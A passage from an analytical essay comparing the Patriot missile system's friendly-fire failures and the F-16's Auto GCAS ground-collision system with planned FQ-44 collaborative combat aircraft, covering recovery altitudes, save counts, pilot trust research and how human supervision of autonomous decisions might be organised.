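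An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, with an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, loses about 210 metres of height pulling out of a 30-degree dive. At that height, it would hit the ground in less than two seconds if it kept diving. Pulling out of a 60-degree dive takes about 780 metres, or nearly 2,600 feet. Popular Science describes a case in which the system took over at about that height from an F-16 pilot who had blacked out over Nevada. A takeover that sounds early may therefore be close to the last moment at which the aircraft can recover.

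The engineers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a pilot who finds the system dangerous or annoying will switch it off, and then it can't save anyone. Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a crash. Waiting until the last moment helps avoid unnecessary activations, because a competent pilot would hardly ever choose to fly so close to hitting the ground. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override the system.

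Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the total at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts it at 11 and 12. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in 2020. The manufacturer has an interest in a high number, and counting a save requires judging what would otherwise have happened. That is easy when the pilot was unconscious, as in several of these cases. Saving about one F-16 a year is also believable, since the Air Force used to lose between two and three a year when pilots flew into the ground.

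The totals do not include unwanted activations, which are just as important for judging whether the system gets in the pilot's way. If the aircraft fitted with it flew 150,000 hours a year and it pulled up needlessly once every 10,000 hours, pilots would experience 15 needless activations for each real save. Most would probably accept this, because a needless pull-up usually wastes a few seconds and spoils a manoeuvre, though it could be dangerous in close formation.

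Nhut Ho, Joseph Lyons and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots about the system and published their first-year results in 2017. The pilots generally trusted it, partly because they knew of lives it had saved, but they remained somewhat sceptical and tended to blame its faults on hardware. They did not think an activation would damage a pilot's reputation. However, the researchers also found that a display cue showing when the system is about to act might change how pilots fly, for instance by encouraging them to go closer to the limit. Interviews can show why pilots say they trust the system, but not whether they trust it the right amount.

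Those reasons for trust depend partly on the kind of failure. A pilot who wakes up in a climbing F-16 knows what happened and can tell the squadron. Test pilots and engineers at Edwards Air Force Base met a trainee whom the system had saved after a blackout (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). Patriot crews had few chances to learn like this. Hawley doubts that the crew who shot down White knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

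### Which parts of a CCA resemble each system

An FQ-44 would make some decisions that resemble Patriot's and others that resemble Auto GCAS's, so the comparison has to take its decisions separately.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Auto GCAS | FQ-44 on the patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of task | Classify objects in crowded airspace and attack some of them | Avoid the ground | Many tasks, from holding a line to sorting contacts |
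| Clarity of an error | Often unclear until after the shot | Usually clear within seconds | Clear in a near-collision, unclear when the agent dismisses a contact |
| Time available | Between under 10 seconds and a minute | A few seconds | Seconds when evading, minutes on a quiet patrol |
| Feedback | Rare and often late | After each activation | Good if the debrief covers the event, otherwise little |
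| Who bears the cost of a mistake | Friendly aircrew if it fires wrongly; the crew and those they protect if it fails to fire | Mainly the pilot on board | Other people if it attacks or hits them; otherwise mostly the aircraft's owner |

Keeping an FQ-44 above a minimum height or outside a border is much like what Auto GCAS does. The limit is clear, the software can calculate the last safe moment, and no supervisor over a data link could react as fast. Keeping it away from the F-22 is harder because the F-22's pilot may turn without warning. The Air Force has developed a related system to prevent mid-air collisions and, according to Air Combat Command, wants to combine it with Auto GCAS.

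After Auto GCAS saves an F-16, control returns to a pilot who can see that something went wrong. The FQ-44 has no pilot on board, so control would return to the agent that had just flown towards the ground and might do so again. It would be better for the aircraft to hold a simple, safe course until the supervisor gives it a new task.

Identifying a radar contact is much more like Patriot's task. No formula gives the last safe moment to decide whether a contact is an airliner, and the supervisor mostly sees the software's conclusions. If the agent wrongly dismisses a contact and nothing happens, perhaps nobody will ever find out. Approval by the F-22 pilot protects against such mistakes only if the pilot has other information and time to use it, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked both.

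An FQ-44 has one advantage over a Patriot battery. The Patriot crew thought a missile was about to hit them, so waiting seemed likely to kill them. Nobody is aboard an FQ-44, so a commander can order it to risk destruction rather than fire at something it hasn't identified. It can also fly closer for a better look. The advantage shrinks when it is protecting the F-22 or a tanker, because a delay then endangers the people on board.

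Neither Patriot nor Auto GCAS is a learning agent, so their records don't cover the problems that learning can introduce. After the Tornado's loss, investigators could examine Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and see that they were too broad. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may contain no explicit criteria, and engineers would have to infer what it responds to from thousands of simulated cases. Auto GCAS has also worked in much the same way for years, so pilots can learn from each other's experience, but a new version of a learning agent could make that experience out of date. These problems will be smaller for the first CCAs if, as General Kunkel suggested, they rely mainly on simple rules.

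CCA development already avoids one of the faults Hawley found in the development of Patriot. He criticised the Pentagon for fixing requirements at the start and leaving most evaluation until the design was nearly finished. The Experimental Operations Unit gives companies pilots' feedback while the CCA software is still changing.

He also observed that upgrades gradually turned Patriot's operators into supervisors over 25 years, but the Army continued to treat them much as before in its training and tests. CCAs will start out tethered to an F-22 and may become more independent with each software release. The Air Force could guard against the same problem by listing, for every release, the decisions that have moved from the pilot to the agent, and by retesting pilots on the supervision each one now requires.
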